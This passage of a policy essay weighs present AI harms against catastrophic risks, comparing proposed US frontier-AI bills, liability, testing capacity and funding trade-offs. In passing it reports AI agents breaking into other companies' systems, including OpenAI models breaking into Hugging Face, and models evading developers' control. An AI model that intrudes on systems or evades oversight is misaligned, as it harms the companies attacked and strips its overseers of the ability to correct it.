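Baum thought it would often be best to emphasise near-term issues, because researchers and officials were more interested in them. Some of the people drawn in by those issues might later come to care about the far future too. This advice depended on the politics of the time. By December 2026, Congress was debating rules for catastrophic risks, and Coxon's warning of extinction had received far more coverage than break-ins by AI agents. Presentists may now gain more from public fear of catastrophe than futurists do from public interest in present harms.

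The best opportunities in Baum's proposal require no sacrifice from either side, but the proposal gives little guidance on dividing money or time once they run out. It also leaves presentists with allies who may be unreliable, because a futurist who supports work on bias only to recruit people has no reason to continue once recruitment no longer depends on it.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, makes a related proposal based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". In such an agreement, people support the same rule for different reasons and don't try to settle whose reason is right. The philosopher Jacques Maritain similarly recalled that, in the discussions that led to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, people with violently opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

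Stix and Maas suggest that researchers cooperate on selected AI policies while keeping their separate views. For example, two people could both support a law requiring companies to report break-ins by AI agents, one because the victims deserve to know and the other because the reports could give early warning of a loss of control.

The agreement can fail when officials have to interpret the rule, because they may need to know its purpose. Baum mentions a suggestion that laws use general wording, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", so that they don't go out of date. A presentist and a futurist could both vote for a law with that wording and then disagree about how it applies to almost every design.

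### Rules for present harms as first steps

Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024) that many rules for present harms are also first steps towards regulating advanced AI. Lawmakers can amend an existing law more easily than write a new one. If a government already screens models for discrimination, it can add tests for other dangers later.

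Their main example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers looking for abusive answers also learn how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Another example is liability. A company that has to pay for crashes by its self-driving cars has a reason to test them carefully in unfamiliar conditions, and it may do the same with later systems. Tokson and colleagues think concern about long-term risk can also help address near-term harms, since fear of catastrophe can bring a privacy law money and votes from people who would not otherwise have supported it.

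The argument is most convincing for testing, because the same staff and equipment can look for both kinds of danger. It is weaker for rules about how people use AI. For example, regulators learn little about controlling a system that evades its developers by making landlords explain why their software rejected a tenant.

First steps can also be reversed, and lawmakers can't extend testing requirements to advanced AI after repealing them. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version, based on giving people notice, removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends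 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The proposals before Congress in December 2026

Congress has so far passed no law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals for binding rules. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would do this:

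- **FRONTIER Act.** Independent organisations would check the developers' precautions, but the government would set no binding safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Independent organisations would test models, and a developer would need approval before releasing one.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

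The table shows which harms the three main measures would cover. The first row uses the definition of catastrophic risk from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Present harms it reaches | Catastrophic risks it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Very large cyberattacks or thefts by AI agents | Help with making weapons; evasion of human control | Biased hiring, faulty benefits software, harms that build up over many incidents |
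| Liability (SAFE AI) | Damage from an agent that breaks into another company's computers | Accidents that a company could afford to pay for | Harm from systems that work as intended; losses too large for anyone to pay |
| Release approval (MONITOR, SAFE AI) | Dangerous abilities that testers find in time | The same abilities, before outsiders can use them | Harmful uses of approved models; older and simpler systems |

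Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An agent that shut down the computers of several hospitals could qualify. If agents cheated a million people out of $2,000 each in separate conversations, the total loss would be $2 billion, but probably no single incident would come close to the limit. A chatbot that encouraged users, one at a time, to hurt themselves would not qualify either.

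The same definition omits some long-term risks, such as accumulative catastrophe and gradual disempowerment, because neither has to come from a single incident. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it wouldn't cover a government that used AI surveillance legally to make itself impossible to remove.

Another part of the bill could expose a disagreement between its supporters. It would require assessors to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would save a million lives through better medicine but carries a one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the expected loss is 800,000 lives and the model passes. If 100 trillion future people count too, the expected loss is 10 billion lives and it fails. The bill's definition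 doesn't specify whose lives count, so two members of Congress could vote for it without realising that they disagree, leaving the assessor to decide.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might have helped Hugging Face recover its costs after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. It wouldn't help a bookkeeper whose employer replaced her with AI, because the AI would be doing what its developer intended. It also might not help a person harmed by their own chatbot, because that person might not count as a third party.

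The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes than it looks, because a company can't lose more than it owns and nobody could sue after an extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion.

Release approval may also come too late, because a model could evade control while its developer is still testing it. The SAFE AI Act would cover this case because evaluators would test models before internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

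Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, two-thirds of the way through the three years for which Christiano gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control.

None of the bills would help someone in Bismillah Bee's position, because a record-matching system isn't a frontier model. Americans in a similar position would have to rely on state laws and general laws against discrimination, so it matters whether a federal law overrides state rules. The *Great American AI Act*, a wider draft from June 2026, would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Bullock (2026) judges in *Congress Should Do Something* that this draft had the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed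 but would do more harm than good, because it overrode so many state laws. The current proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

### One budget and three projects

Suppose a foundation has £10 million and must choose between three invented projects, each of which costs the whole amount:

- **Repair** corrects faulty benefits systems. It does as much good for present victims as saving 4,000 lives, and has no effect on the chance of catastrophe.
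- **Containment** tests ways of controlling advanced models in a laboratory. It helps nobody today but reduces the chance of extinction by one in 10 million.
- **Audit** checks AI agents before companies release them. It does as much good for present victims as saving 2,500 lives and reduces the chance of extinction by 0.6 in 10 million.

Repair is as effective as the best charities, which save about 4 lives for £10,000, and Containment is as effective as Greaves and MacAskill guess AI safety work to be. If humanity goes on facing a 20% risk of extinction every century, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives, and Containment saves 5,000 lives in expectation. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves 800.

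| Project | Present harms have final value, and future people count | Present harms count only as risk factors, and future people count | Present harms have final value, but future people don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Containment | 5,000 | 5,000 | 800 |
| Audit | 5,500 | 3,000 | 2,980 |

In this example, each view puts a different project first, so it makes a big difference whether present harms matter only instrumentally. Audit comes first when both kinds of benefit count. When present harms count only as risk factors, Audit gets no credit for the 2,500 lives' worth of good it does now, and Containment comes first. When future people don't count, Repair comes first.

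With 100 trillion future people, Containment would save 10 million lives, Audit about 6 million and Repair still 4,000, so the ranking would be the same whether or not present harms had final value. Audit would come first only if it reduced the risk by at least 99.975% as much as Containment does. A longtermist who uses figures this large and wants the best use of each pound can therefore support Baum's shared projects only when they give up almost none of the effect on the far future.

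### Where the measures conflict

The two concerns can compete for regulators' time. A rule that every model must pass a test is only as effective as the agency that does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which would need enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. Suppose CAISI has 60 testers, and testing a model takes ten of them one month. It can then test 72 models a year. If 20 of the testers start checking the software that employers use to screen job applicants, the others can test only 48.

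Dividing the work between the states and the federal government could help, because each would draw on different staff. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, suggested that states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks. But states would need the money and the will to do their part, and Colorado's retreat shows that a state may not keep its rules when a company and the federal government sue it.

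Slowing AI development could give safety researchers and displaced workers more time, but it might delay new treatments for patients. Dario Amodei wants a law to slow the most dangerous steps, possibly with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because AI has "great benefits", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Bernie Sanders accepts that AI is valuable in healthcare but wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

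If a 90-day wait delayed a drug that would save 100 people a day, 9,000 more people would die. To make up for those deaths, the wait would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 900,000 if only people alive today count, or one in 11 billion if 100 trillion future people count as well. Bostrom's timing model implies that people who expect superintelligence to add centuries to their lives would lose even more from a delay. The conflict is smaller if lawmakers limit only self-improving systems and leave specialised medical AI alone.

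**Open models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and change it. People can then remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. Rules for present harms might discourage such releases, which Tokson and colleagues count as an advantage. But open models also let outsiders look for bias and test remedies without a company's permission. Chen and colleagues, for example, searched for remedies using small models that anyone can download. Hospitals and small firms may also want to run a model on their own computers so that they don't have to send private data elsewhere.

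Exempting smaller models can reduce this conflict. The FRONTIER Act applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, so it would not cover small open models. Releasing the weights of a model above that threshold could require a new risk assessment. But the July text from the U.S. House lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the calculations, the model could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

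**Surveillance and privacy.** To catch someone who is using AI to design a weapon, a company may have to monitor everyone's conversations. Suppose a billion people use a model and 100 of them are planning an attack. A monitor that detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent people will flag 99 plotters and about a million innocent people. If officials investigate those people or cut off their access without a proper appeal, the programme will create many more cases like Bee's.

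This conflict also exists within the long-term concern. A system that can find bomb-makers can also find dissidents, so a measure against one catastrophe could make it easier to establish a permanent tyranny. Rules that limit who sees the flagged conversations and how long anyone keeps them would reduce both dangers but might make some plotters harder to catch.

### What happens when budgets shrink

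If the foundation has £20 million instead of £10 million, it can fund two projects, and people who hold any of the three views in the table would choose Audit as one of them. They support Audit for different reasons (an incompletely theorized agreement), so they have no need to argue. If the budget falls back to £10 million, only the people who count both kinds of benefit still choose Audit. The others move their money to Containment or Repair, although their views haven't changed. If the largest funders treat present harms only as risk factors, present victims lose all the help they would have received from Audit.

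The grants that count as evidence against the distraction hypothesis can't rule this out, because donors made them while funding was growing.

The order of priority is already visible in Congress. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act also required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft's sponsors later split it into separate bills for different committees. Congress can therefore pass the rules on catastrophic risk without the rest. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* openly defends making outside checks voluntary for everyday risks, such as chatbots that steer a teenager towards self-harm, but mandatory for catastrophic ones.

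In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that an alliance with longtermists is likely to fail. They set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. It takes both present and long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on accountability today and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think this stops when longtermists treat existential risk as categorically more important, because one framework is then "designed to override the other". They also deny that a large enough benefit elsewhere can simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

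Their criticism applies to a funder who multiplies every small change in risk by 100 trillion people, but not to everyone who fears extinction. Audit came first when 50 billion lives were at stake, and someone who counts only people alive today can support safety work without letting it override everything else. Appealing to rights doesn't remove the need to choose, either. An organisation with six investigators still has to decide whether to look at hiring software or benefits software first. AlgorithmWatch is developing assessments that compare risks to fundamental rights, with contributions from different groups and a clear account of the method's limits.

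Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that longtermists underestimate the chance that some present harms will lead to catastrophe. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate against existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but say empirical research is needed to establish how far longtermists neglect such routes. If they are right, Repair also reduces the chance of catastrophe and deserves a higher place in the table. But campaigners who rely on this argument alone risk losing their funding if the research finds that the effect is small.

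The weaker partner is safer getting firm commitments while both sides still need each other. For example, a law could reserve a fixed share of an agency's budget for present harms, or give victims a right to sue that doesn't depend on an official's priorities. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a similar framework, under which high-risk AI systems would need federal approval before release and each company's board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The other directors could outvote these two, but they would keep their seats even if every other director cared only about extinction.
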